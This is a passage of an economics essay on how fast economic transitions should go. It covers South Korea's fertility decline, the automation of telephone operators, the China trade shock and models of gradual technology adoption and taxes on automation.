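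Goldin's data support the link with housework. Women in Japan and Italy do about three hours more unpaid work a day than men, compared with less than one hour more in Sweden and Denmark. Across the twelve countries, each additional hour in this gap is associated with about 0.19 fewer children per woman. The pattern is about as strong in a sample of twenty countries. But most of the fast growers are Catholic or Orthodox, and Japan and Korea have strong traditions of family lineage, so religion or older family customs could explain both the housework and the low fertility. In *Does the Pace of Economic Growth Affect Fertility Rates*, VerBruggen made a rough check on a wider set of countries and noted that not all fast growers had necessarily gone through the sudden disruption Goldin has in mind.

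Korea's fertility rate is far below Goldin's line. Korean women do nearly three hours more housework a day than men, according to The Korea Herald's *Nobel economist links South Korea's birth rate crisis to women's housework burden* (2025). For a gap that size, the line predicts about 1.3 children per woman, but the actual rate in 2019 was 0.92.

### Other explanations for low fertility

In *Korea's Unborn Future*, an OECD study, Pareliussen calculates that women born between 1941 and 1945 had 3.95 children on average, while women born between 1971 and 1975, about the age of their daughters, had 1.69.

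| Date | Children per woman |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 6 |
| 1970 | 4.5 |
| 1983 | 2.1 |
| 2002 | 1.18 |
| 2023 | 0.72 |
| 2025 | 0.80 |
| 2026, third quarter | 0.90 |

The fall to about two children was mostly what people wanted. The government promoted birth control from 1962, and Pareliussen thinks this met an existing demand. The number of children Koreans call ideal has stayed at around two ever since, so the lasting problem is the fall below that.

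Goldin's model does not easily explain the steepest part of that later fall. Fertility rose slightly to about 1.3 in the early 2010s, then dropped to 0.72. Economic growth had slowed long before that drop, which in her model should have eased the conflict. Something else probably pushed the rate down after 2015.

The cost of housing is one possible cause of South Korea's low birth rate, because almost all Korean births are within marriage and expensive housing seems to discourage people from marrying. House prices doubled between 2013 and 2019, and a Korean study that Pareliussen cites found that this made people 4 to 5.7 per cent less likely to marry. But the number of marriages fell by about a quarter over the same years, so housing appears to explain only a small part of the fall.

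Education probably matters more. Almost 80 per cent of schoolchildren had private tutoring in 2023, and their parents spent roughly a tenth of their disposable income on it. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) models parents who care how their children do relative to other people's. When one family spends more, others feel pressure to spend more too, and people have fewer children so that they can afford it. In the model, fertility would be 28 per cent higher without this competition. That would have raised the 2023 rate to about 0.92, which is still very low.

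Long working hours and damage to mothers' careers also make it harder to have children. Korean mothers lose about 66 per cent of their long-term earnings, mainly because many leave work and can return only to insecure, badly paid jobs. Until 2018 the legal maximum working week was 68 hours, including overtime. It is now 52, and Pareliussen thinks the lower limit may have started to help, although there is no clear evidence yet.

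Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (2026). More people are now in their early thirties, which raises the number of births, but the fertility rate, which adjusts for age, has risen too. Part of the increase probably comes from couples who postponed marriage during the pandemic and have since married. Even at a fertility rate of 0.9 children per woman, each generation would be less than half the size of the one before.

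Korea's norms are better described as changing at different speeds than as all lagging behind incomes. In 1994 almost every married woman in Korea thought she had a duty to have children, and by 2021 only about 30 per cent did. Yet Koreans are still more likely than people in any other OECD country to say that a young child suffers if the mother works. Women can now choose not to have children without much disapproval, but they can't easily combine motherhood with a career.

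### What a slower Korea would have been like

If Korea's income per head had grown by 2 per cent a year from the late 1950s, more than twice as fast as in industrialising Britain, it would have been about $3,500 in 2005 instead of $27,000. People born in 1945 would have spent their whole working lives in a poor country. Some would have died earlier, and few would have seen their children go to university. Compared with that, the harm caused by Korea's rapid growth looks worth accepting on average, although the people who suffered most of it were often not the ones who gained most.

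The repression is the cost least attributable to speed, since growth continued without it. Long hours, competition for a few good jobs and high house prices in Seoul are harder to classify. Hwang and colleagues link them to rapid industrialisation, but these problems also depend on how employers promote people, where the jobs are and how universities select students. A government could change all three without slowing growth.

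Rapid ageing is more directly a result of speed. Fertility fell from 4.5 to 2.1 in thirteen years, so very large generations came just before much smaller ones. The large generations helped the economy grow while they were working. In 2000 Korea had 11 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64. It now has 31, and the OECD expects 80 by 2050. A slower fall to the same fertility rate would have spread this increase over more decades. Later retirement and immigration can soften the effect, but a higher birth rate would take about twenty years to add workers.

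## Telephone operators and the China trade shock: two rapid job losses in the United States

South Korea's factories mostly hired young people who had no trade to lose. A growing economy may do much less for people who lose jobs they are already settled in. In the 1920s and 1930s, telephone exchanges in one American city after another replaced most of their local operators within a few minutes. Between 2000 and 2007, China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 2.0 to 7.9 per cent. Economists have studied how each change affected the original workers, the places where they lived and the young people who came after them, and found very different effects on each.

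### Changing over a city in minutes

In a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Every new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the work grew faster than the network. With *n* subscribers,

possible connections = n(n − 1) / 2

A town with 1,000 telephones had about half a million possible connections, and a city with 100,000 had about five billion. Calls in large cities had to pass through more operators, and the cost of manual service rose quickly. By 1920 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half of its workforce.

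Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves. Each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete the circuit. Inventors had a working system by the early 1890s, but AT&T's engineers did not recommend it for large cities until 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to the fact that almost every other activity in the business depended on how the operators worked. AT&T had to adapt both the company and the machines before it could use them, much as factory owners did with electric motors. Even then, mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets. It spread as the equipment improved and cities grew.

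Preparing an exchange took two or three years. The local company needed permission from regulators, dial telephones, a new numbering plan and new directories. The change itself, called a cutover, took only a few minutes, as workers cut the wires to the switchboards and connected the machines. Nationally, 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The Depression and wartime limits on copper slowed the work, and the last exchanges switched in 1978.

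The national figures below, from the census, barely show the loss of work.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | White, American-born women aged 16 to 25, % of operators | Married, % of operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 72 | 8 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 69 | 12 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 59 | 23 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 28 | 40 |

Telephone companies employed more operators in 1940 than in 1920 because the network was growing and long-distance calls, information and emergencies still required people. Those jobs went to experienced women, while the beginners' jobs disappeared city by city.

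### What happened to the operators

The dates of the cutovers allow a good test of their effects because similar places could switch many years apart. Larger cities generally switched earlier, but regional managers made the decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) collected the dates for *Answering the Call of Automation* from company records and newspapers. They focused on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

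To follow individual women, they had to find them again in the next census, ten years later, when many had married and changed their names. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had put together online, and traced about 27,000 operators this way. They compared most of these women with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood:

effect of a cutover = (operators − neighbours, in cities that switched) − (operators − neighbours, in other cities)

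This removes anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump, and anything that affected operators everywhere.

In cities without a cutover, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone operators ten years later. A cutover reduced that gap by 8 points, or a third. Few of the displaced women moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to the private switchboards of hotels and hospitals. Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the occupations of operators elsewhere.

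Cutovers hurt women over 25 most. Ten years later, these women were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. The averages also understate how much some women lost. Only 41 per cent of all the women in the comparison were still working after ten years, because many had married and left paid work. A cutover made little difference to a woman who would soon have left anyway, but a woman of thirty who had meant to stay lost one of the few careers open to her.

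The government's Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

### The young women who came later

After a cutover, the number of young operators in a city immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. This removed nearly 2 per cent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held at the time. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, so Black women were not among those who lost jobs. Many more young women lost the chance of a first job as an operator, because up to 40 per cent of operators left each year and had to be replaced. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators would hire 40 a year, or 400 in a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 per cent of white,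 American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some time.

Yet the employment rate of later cohorts hardly changed. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, it rose by 0.03 percentage points after a cutover, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so it is just possible that no other work replaced the operators' jobs, but the occupations these women entered make that unlikely. Among those who worked, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and typists and secretaries by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often found office work at similar pay. Those under 21 were more likely to become waitresses, and the occupations they entered paid about 2 per cent less on average.

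Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the new jobs, since companies usually raised their charges after a cutover. Offices were hiring more women nationwide, but the comparison with cities that had not switched largely allows for that. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, and restaurant work did not spread to new industries in the same way. The wage data are also too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

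Feigenbaum and Gross recall in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, an earlier summary of their research, that people in the 1920s and 1930s feared these opportunities had gone for good. That fear was mostly wrong. But in cities that the first years of the Depression hit hardest, employment among young women did fall after a cutover, because there was too little hiring to replace the lost jobs.

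### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

Chinese exports began to grow rapidly in the 1990s, after economic reforms, and grew faster still when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists expected trade with low-wage countries to have modest effects on American workers. They assumed that people would move to other industries and regions, which would spread the losses thinly. In *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson reviewed the research that overturned this view, much of it their own. Consumers had gained, but the costs of adjustment were large and fell on the places whose industries competed with Chinese imports.

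They measured exposure by commuting zone, an area within which most people both live and work:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × rise in Chinese imports relative to the industry's US market)

Suppose two zones each have a fifth of their workers in manufacturing. One makes furniture, and Chinese imports rise by 30 per cent of the furniture market, so its exposure is 0.2 × 30 = 6. The other processes food, and imports rise by 1 per cent of the food market, so its exposure is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the furniture zone then loses more jobs, a general decline of manufacturing can't explain the difference.

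Imports might also rise because Americans wanted more furniture, which would help American factories too. The researchers therefore used only the part of the increase they could predict from China's sales to other rich countries, such as Germany, Japan and Australia. This method works well if those sales grew because Chinese factories had improved, and less well if people in all rich countries were buying more of the same goods.

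In 2013 Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. In 2016, with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that these imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Another study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson followed individual workers from 1992 to 2007. Over those years, workers in industries heavily exposed to Chinese imports lost earnings worth almost half a year's initial pay, compared with workers in lightly exposed ones. Low earners lost the most, while well-paid workers often moved to another employer with little loss of earnings.

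### Jobs returned, mostly for other people

In 2021 Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that the losses had lasted. Imports from China had stopped gaining market share around 2010, but employment rates and incomes in the exposed zones were still depressed in 2019. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used employment records to follow both zones and workers from 2000 to 2019, and the results were more complicated. The table shows the effect of exposure one standard deviation above average, roughly the difference between a hard-hit zone and an ordinary one.

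| Change compared with an average zone | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age people in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age people in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age people in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, percentage points | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019, a hard-hit zone had lost about one manufacturing job in seven beyond what an average zone had lost. After 2010 it gained so many jobs outside manufacturing that total employment grew faster than elsewhere, but its employment rate stayed lower because its population grew too. In 2000 about 74.6 per cent of working-age people had jobs. With 2.1 more jobs per 100 people and a population 4 per cent larger, the rate becomes 76.7 / 1.04, or about 73.8 per cent. The estimate for the employment rate in 2019 is not statistically significant, so the evidence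 that people were still less likely to work is weaker than the evidence that good jobs were scarcer.

More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the others were in shops, restaurants and hotels. The lowest-paid third of jobs accounted for 62 per cent of the net gain in employment, and the best-paid third for only 6 per cent. College graduates received over 95 per cent of the net gain, although most of the lost factory jobs had belonged to people without degrees. Women gained much more than men. Most of the people who filled the new jobs had been under 18 in 2000 or were immigrants taking their first job in the United States.

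Few factory workers moved into the growing industries. Such moves account for less than 15 per cent of the fall in manufacturing employment and less than 6 per cent of the growth in other work. People in exposed zones also became less likely to take a job elsewhere, perhaps because they had family nearby, because housing had become cheaper, or because other towns that might have hired them were also in trouble. Most factory workers did not leave work altogether, but Autor and colleagues conclude that they never fully recovered their earnings and "age in place" while the community changes around them.

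Total employment in these places had recovered by 2019, but the recovery did little for the people who had lost their jobs. Many of the workers laid off fifteen years earlier still lived in the same towns and earned less than they would have without the layoffs.

### Objections about the national effect

All these estimates compare one zone with another, so they can't show by themselves how national employment changed. Suppose imports eliminate two jobs per hundred people in one zone, while cheaper components and new export orders add two per hundred in another zone of the same size. The comparison shows a difference of four, yet the national total has not changed. The comparison also misses any effect that is equal in every zone, such as lower shop prices. The estimate of 2.0 to 2.4 million lost jobs therefore depends on further assumptions about the places with little exposure to imports.

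Some economists argue that the national effect was small or even positive. Robert Feenstra and his co-authors found that global trade as a whole, including exports, added to American manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in manufacturing employment. In 2019 Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro estimated from a model of the whole economy that the China shock cost about half a million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 but made Americans about 0.2 per cent better off on average. Their model relies on people moving between regions in the long run, but workers in exposed zones mostly did not move.

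The critics have a strong case about the total effect, which nobody has measured reliably. But a few people can lose a lot even when there is a small gain on average. If everyone else gains slightly from cheaper furniture, the furniture maker who loses his job is no better off unless somebody compensates him.

Other countries faced the same rapid rise in Chinese competition, with different results. Germany lost fewer manufacturing jobs because it exported much more to China. In Japan, the regions with the largest growth in Chinese imports gained jobs because their factories bought cheap components and increased their own exports.

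### Why the outcomes differed

The trade shock differed from the loss of operators' jobs most obviously in size. A cutover to dial removed operators' jobs equal to 0.66 per cent of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who made up less than a tenth of adults. In a hard-hit zone, import competition removed factory jobs equal to 1.4 per cent of the whole working-age population. Even after allowing for older operators, whom the first figure omits, the trade shock was probably more than ten times as large for the local economy. The smooth adjustment to dial telephones is therefore weak evidence that a town could absorb a larger loss as quickly.

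Turnover also helped the telephone companies. If 40 per cent of operators leave each year, only 36 of every 100 remain after two years of preparation, and a company that hires temporary staff in the meantime has few people to dismiss. This calculation exaggerates the effect because the long-serving operators, who were the ones who suffered, left less often. Manufacturing workers were older than other workers, and many had expected to stay. The operators over 25 and the factory workers had similar experiences, which suggests that the time a person has invested in a job matters more than whether a machine or a foreign competitor takes it.

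The trade losses were also concentrated, with more than 90 per cent falling on a third of manufacturing. The affected industries, such as textiles, clothing, furniture, toys and electronics, often dominated their towns. When the factories closed, local governments collected less tax and cut services, and more children grew up in poverty. In contrast, cities where machines replaced telephone operators kept the rest of their economies, and most were growing, which was why AT&T had needed the machines.

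Both groups lived in an economy that eventually created other work. *Telephone Operators* (2024), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, draws the usual conclusion from the operators' case that the ultimate answer to lost jobs is growth in other employment, with unemployment insurance and training to help people through the transition. The exposed zones show that this answer can be of limited help to the people who lost the jobs. Employment there grew by more than enough after 2010 to replace the lost jobs, but the growth came about a decade late and mostly in jobs that went to other people.

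The operators' towns did better even though the operators had less public support. The United States had no national unemployment insurance until 1935, although telephone companies did ask local employers to help find jobs for displaced operators, and everyone knew the date of a cutover in advance. By 2000 workers could claim unemployment insurance, and those who lost jobs to imports could apply for paid retraining through Trade Adjustment Assistance. These payments replaced only a small part of lost earnings, but the retraining seems to have worked for those who received it. Benjamin Hyman estimated in 2018 that it raised their earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

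### The pace of change at one workplace

Nationally, both job losses look slow enough to have happened through attrition. AT&T took six decades to replace manual exchanges, and most operators stayed for only a few years. Manufacturing's share of American employment fell by about a third between 2000 and 2019, from 14.2 to 9.2 per cent. If people work for forty years, nearly half of those employed in 2000 would have retired by 2019, so in principle factories could have shrunk that much without dismissing anyone.

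They did not shrink that way, because many of the losses came from factory closures. When a factory closes, workers of thirty-five lose their jobs along with workers of sixty-four, however slowly the industry as a whole declines. A cutover was just as abrupt for a city's operators. The speed of the employer's decision is what matters to the individual worker, so spreading the change over sixty years of diffusion or nineteen years of decline did not protect the people affected.

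Displaced workers had more places to look for the same job when the losses were staggered across cities. Telephone cutovers happened at different times, so an operator in Lawrence could still look for the same job in Lowell, and some displaced operators did find work at exchanges in other cities. Operators over 20 became more likely to move after a cutover. Chinese competition hit furniture towns throughout the United States within a few years, so a worker who left one had few others to go to. If the same number of closures had been spread over thirty years, the first factories would still have closed, but more of the others would have been open to hire their workers.

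Later cohorts had the most time to adapt, since they could choose their work after the change. Young women in the telephone cities adapted well. In the trade-exposed zones, factory work fell over the long run mainly because fewer young, white, American-born men without degrees entered it. By 2019, people without degrees as a group had caught up in the number of jobs but held fewer well-paid ones.

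## Economic models of how fast a transition should go

Staggering the factory closures would have helped American furniture workers, but it would also have delayed cheaper furniture. Economists have built models to work out when such a delay is worthwhile. In most of them, the economy reaches the same final state whether the transition is fast or slow, so any difference in welfare comes from the transition itself.

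### Shrinking by retirement

If careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, about 2.5 per cent of an occupation's workers leave each year. Suppose that nobody replaces them and that departures stay at 2.5 per cent of those remaining. The occupation then halves without a single dismissal in

ln 0.5 / ln 0.975 ≈ 27 years

If everyone retired after exactly 40 years, an occupation that stopped hiring would halve in 20 years. Most of the models below assume that workers leave at a constant rate, which makes halving take longer. At that rate, if the occupation halves in five years, about 12 per cent of the original workforce leaves normally and another 38 per cent has to move to other work.

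| Years in which the occupation halves | Leave normally, % of original workforce | Must move, % of original workforce | Must move per year, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 38 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

Most of the increase in forced moves comes from shortening the transition from 27 years to five. Shortening it from five years to one adds fewer than ten people per hundred, but they all look for work at the same time.

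The result depends heavily on turnover. If turnover were as high as it was among telephone operators, an occupation could shrink by half through attrition in under a year and a half.

### Waiting for a new generation

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) asked why the workforce adjusts faster to some technologies than to others. They compared American men's occupations after 1900, when electricity and assembly lines changed manufacturing, with those after 1980, when computers and communications technology spread.

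In the occupations that gained most from computing, relative wages rose in the 1980s, but relative employment hardly rose until after 2000. If employers' demand for these skills had simply grown slowly, wages should have risen slowly too. In manufacturing occupations, employment grew quickly between 1900 and 1920 and the wage premium barely changed. Workers over 30 moved into manufacturing almost as readily as younger ones, but they hardly moved into computing occupations.

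Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar attribute the difference to skills. The manufacturing jobs that were growing in 1900 involved a mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks similar to that of other jobs, while the computing jobs of 1980 did not. In their model, existing workers can switch jobs only with the skills they already have, while new workers choose their skills when they start, based on the wages they expect. One worker in 36 leaves the workforce each year. They assume existing workers cannot switch into computing at all but could switch into early manufacturing very easily.

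With those assumptions, the model fits both episodes well. People already working when computing arrived could expect to miss half of the eventual adjustment during their careers, while those of 1900 could expect to see nearly all of it. A simple calculation shows where a figure like one half can come from. If people leave the workforce at rate *d* and the economy closes a share *s* of the remaining gap each year, then

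expected share missed = d / (d + s)

which is one half when the economy adjusts only as fast as people leave.

Adão and his co-authors chose how easily workers could switch in order to match each episode, which makes the fit less impressive. They acknowledge that the measured difference in tasks may not explain all of the gap. They also had no detailed task data for 1900, so they used later descriptions of the same occupations.

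Slow adjustment reduces welfare in this model because the gains arrive late and go mostly to people who had not yet started work. If existing workers could switch moderately easily, the welfare loss from the slow transition would fall by about a third. But faster technology doesn't make generations turn over faster. If one worker in 36 leaves and is replaced each year, new entrants make up 13 per cent of the workforce after five years and half after 25. If a technology spread in five years and needed unfamiliar skills, most workers would lack them. In a later summary, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) describe equipping workers with the relevant skills as the basic challenge of AI too.

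### A temporary tax on machines and imports

Adão and his co-authors studied who moves into the growing jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, looked at people stuck in the shrinking ones. They picture the economy as a set of islands, each standing for a type of job. On some islands, a machine or a foreign supplier learns to make the same product more cheaply, and its cost keeps falling. Workers there can earn no more than the machine costs, including any tax on it:

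wage on a disrupted island = (1 + tax) / productivity of the new technology

Wages on the other islands rise because the disrupted products become cheaper. Displaced workers reach those islands at a fixed yearly rate, which reflects the time it takes to retrain or find a job. Everyone gains eventually, but a worker who moves late may lose a lot first.

A tax on the new technology keeps wages on the disrupted islands higher for longer. The main part of the formula for the best tax multiplies three quantities:

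tax ≈ (wages of workers still on the island / spending on the technology) × (extra value of income to those workers, compared with the average person) × (percentage fall in their wage per 1 per cent more use of the technology)

The tax falls to zero in the long run because the workers leave. It should also fall sooner if a high tax discourages them from moving.

Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1985, to Chinese imports from 1991, and to Colombia's removal of trade barriers from 1990. To match what had happened to workers' pay, they set the rate of movement at 2.7 per cent a year for routine workers, 1.8 per cent for workers facing Chinese imports, and 3 per cent in Colombia. Even with another 2 per cent a year leaving through generational turnover, half of the routine workers would still be on their islands after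 almost 15 years.

| | Routine jobs | Chinese imports | Colombian trade reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced group, % of workforce | 28 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Their welfare loss without a tax, % | 1–3 | about 10–12 | 10–12 |
| Best initial tax, % | 7–16 | 6–15 | 6–14 |
| Gain to them from the best policy, percentage points | 2–4 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Cost to everyone else, percentage points | 1–2 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.1–0.2 |

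The ranges reflect different assumptions about whether workers can save, borrow or share risks. When they can save, the best policy holds back almost all automation for about five years. This is equivalent to announcing the technology and promising to wait before using it, so that workers can save and start to move.

These benefits depend on a judgement about fairness. For routine jobs, 28 per cent of workers gain 2 to 4 points and 72 per cent lose 1 to 2. In a rough total, the losses are at least as large as the gains. Lehr and Restrepo find the policy worthwhile because they count a dollar as worth more to someone whose income has fallen. Most people would probably agree with that, but someone who cares only about total income would reject the tax.

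In the same model, slowing the technology itself reduces welfare. When Lehr and Restrepo made automation advance 50 per cent more slowly, welfare fell by 0.42 per cent, even without a tax. The same slowdown in Chinese imports reduced it by 0.05 per cent. A 1 per cent tax stops only the purchases that would have saved less than 1 per cent, and the government can hand out the revenue. If slower engineering makes every machine 1 per cent more expensive, every buyer pays the extra cost and nobody receives it.

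### Workers who cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) supports a similar policy without relying on a preference for equality. In the model, displaced workers wait for a chance to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and permanently lose some of their skill. They expect to earn more later but can't borrow enough to live on until then.

Suppose that automation lowers a worker's income by $100 this year and raises it by $110 next year. A worker who can borrow at 5 per cent interest would come out ahead. One who can't borrow may have to miss a rent payment, and would turn down the exchange. Firms decide how much to automate by discounting future profits at the market interest rate, so they don't account for the extra harm that early losses do to workers who can't borrow. As a result, firms automate too fast.

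In theory, a tax combined with help for workers to move could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. But the policy that Beraja and Zorzi calculated for the United States makes some people worse off. Under it, half of the automation takes place in 22 years instead of 16. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Welfare rises by 0.80 per cent for displaced workers, but falls by 0.19 per cent for other workers and 0.08 per cent for new generations, and the overall gain is 0.20 per cent.

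An earlier draft, *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022), put the gain at 4 per cent, twenty times the later figure. Such a large revision suggests that the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that American taxes favour capital over labour and have already led to too much automation. They estimate that the best tax system would raise employment by 4.02 per cent. If they are right, a government could slow automation somewhat by removing tax advantages for capital before introducing any new tax. South Korea, for example, has reduced its tax credits for investment in automation.

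### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) gives a different reason for delay. Their model has no displaced workers. A new technology makes each industry more productive, but it may turn out to cause serious harm, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. Nobody knows at first whether the harm exists. If it does, it appears at some random date, so each quiet year makes it less likely. With an initial probability *p* and a yearly rate of appearance *λ*, the probability after *t* quiet years is

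p × e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p × e^(−λt))

Suppose a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and that, if it is, the harm has a 10 per cent chance of appearing each year. After ten years without harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 8 per cent, and after twenty to 3 per cent. Waiting is valuable because an industry that hasn't adopted the technology can still avoid the damage. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, usually speeding up as evidence of safety grows. Firms adopt too soon because other people bear part of the damage. Taxing all industries at the same rate helps but generally isn't enough, since some carry more risk than others.

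In this model, a technology that improves faster can warrant slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

The model's main weakness as a guide to policy is its assumption that knowledge comes with time. Many harms become visible only when people use a technology, so people would learn very little about them under a complete ban. Limited trials would be better, provided that any harm they caused also stayed limited. The model's answer also depends on the initial probability, which people disagree about most when a technology is new.

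### What delay costs

The simplest cost of delay is lost output. If a technology would permanently raise output by 10 per cent, postponing it for a year costs 10 per cent of a year's output. If it would double output, the same delay costs a year of today's output. A displaced worker, by contrast, can't lose more than their whole income, however productive the technology is. Compensation therefore becomes more attractive as the benefits grow, because there is more to pay it from.

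Lehr and Restrepo also leave out the way a technology can improve with use, as steam engines and cotton mills did. A tax would slow that improvement. Lehr and Restrepo accept that such a technology might deserve a subsidy, and their tax would then offset part of that subsidy.

Health benefits fit badly into these models, which measure consumption. If a treatment would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a three-year delay would result in 30,000 deaths, and no later payment can compensate the people who died. But a tax on machines that replace clerks needn't delay a medicine. In Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, the best tax rate varies widely between technologies. In 2000, it was 8.5 per cent on Chinese leather goods and less than 1 per cent on plastics. When the same general purpose technology does both clerical work and medical research, separating the two uses is harder, and limiting the technology's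 development would delay both.

None of these models includes a rival country that chooses its own speed. Suppose one country taxes automated furniture-making and its neighbour doesn't. The first country will import the neighbour's cheap furniture, and in Lehr and Restrepo's model imports displace workers just as machines do. The first country would have to tax those imports as well, and its exporters would still lose customers abroad. Competition matters less for work that has to be done locally, such as serving in shops. Nevada, for instance, has taxed rides in autonomous vehicles, and a rival state can't easily supply taxi rides in Las Vegas.

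Rivals also weaken the case for waiting to learn about harms when those harms would spread across borders, because a cautious country then bears the risk anyway and gives up the benefits. If the harm would stay within the country that adopts the technology, a cautious country can learn from a reckless one while losing little.

Slow policies can also fail politically. Colombia had planned to lower its trade barriers gradually, but cut its average effective tariff by about 45 percentage points in two years. Its leaders worried that opponents would block a gradual reform halfway, and that firms wouldn't believe in it enough to reorganise. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that such a rapid cut would have been right only if about 20 per cent of displaced workers had moved to other work each year, instead of 3 per cent. Their calculation assumes that the government could have kept its promise to continue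 a gradual reform, which the leaders doubted.

### When to compensate workers instead

Lehr and Restrepo find no reason to tax the technology if a government can pay each displaced worker the right amount, because the country would get the full gain in output and could share it. They argue for a tax because those workers are hard to identify. Officials have to decide whether a worker lost a job to a machine or for some other reason, which is slow, costly and often subjective. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of earnings an area lost to trade, and all government transfers together replaced about ten cents.

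Broader support, such as a basic income, avoids these decisions but also goes to people who have lost nothing. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response to either shock raises the income tax that funds such support by only about one percentage point. Beraja and Zorzi tested wage supplements as an alternative to their tax. To help displaced workers as much as the tax did, the government would have had to pay them about $20,000 each on average, far more in total than the current budget for trade assistance.

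That argument is about budgets, and a large enough gain in output could change it. *Optimal Taxes and Basic Income During an Episode of Automation* considers a society in which workers are the majority and vote in their own interest. In the long run, they tax capital more heavily than labour and use the excess to pay themselves a transfer. The calculation gives no weight to the owners of capital, so it shows what workers would want, but we can infer little from it about what would be fair to everyone.

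Compensation is the better choice when the losses are mainly financial, the government can identify the losers, and the money arrives while they need it. It works especially well for the problem Beraja and Zorzi describe, because a loan or grant replaces the credit that banks refuse to displaced workers. Slowing adoption makes more sense when the harm can't be reversed, or when workers need training that nobody can provide in time.

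### If most occupations shrink at once

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, all displaced workers can find other work because wages rise on the undisrupted islands. That is a reasonable assumption when 1.6 or 28 per cent of the workforce is displaced. If most occupations shrank together, displaced workers might find few growing ones to enter, and new workers wouldn't know which skills to learn. People disagree about whether AI would create enough new work. Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts those who expect large productivity gains to increase demand for human-centred work with those who fear that AI will take over some jobs entirely.

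The models also assume that displaced workers don't get in each other's way. Lehr and Restrepo think crowding is an important reason for gradual change, but they left it out of their calculations. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) builds its model around it. Displaced workers queue for a limited number of retraining places. Faster adoption displaces the same number of people in total but lengthens the queue, and some of those waiting give up and never work again. The best speed is slower than the market's, because firms ignore the queue. The best speed is higher if the country can retrain more people. This is close to Polanyi's comparison of two rates, but adds that a temporary backlog can do permanent damage.

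The queue does more harm when workers are older. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) finds that a country should adopt more slowly when its displaced workers are older. But in an ageing country, delay also means that workers will be older when the change comes. Adopting earlier could then be better, although he thinks the conditions for this are hard to meet in rich countries.

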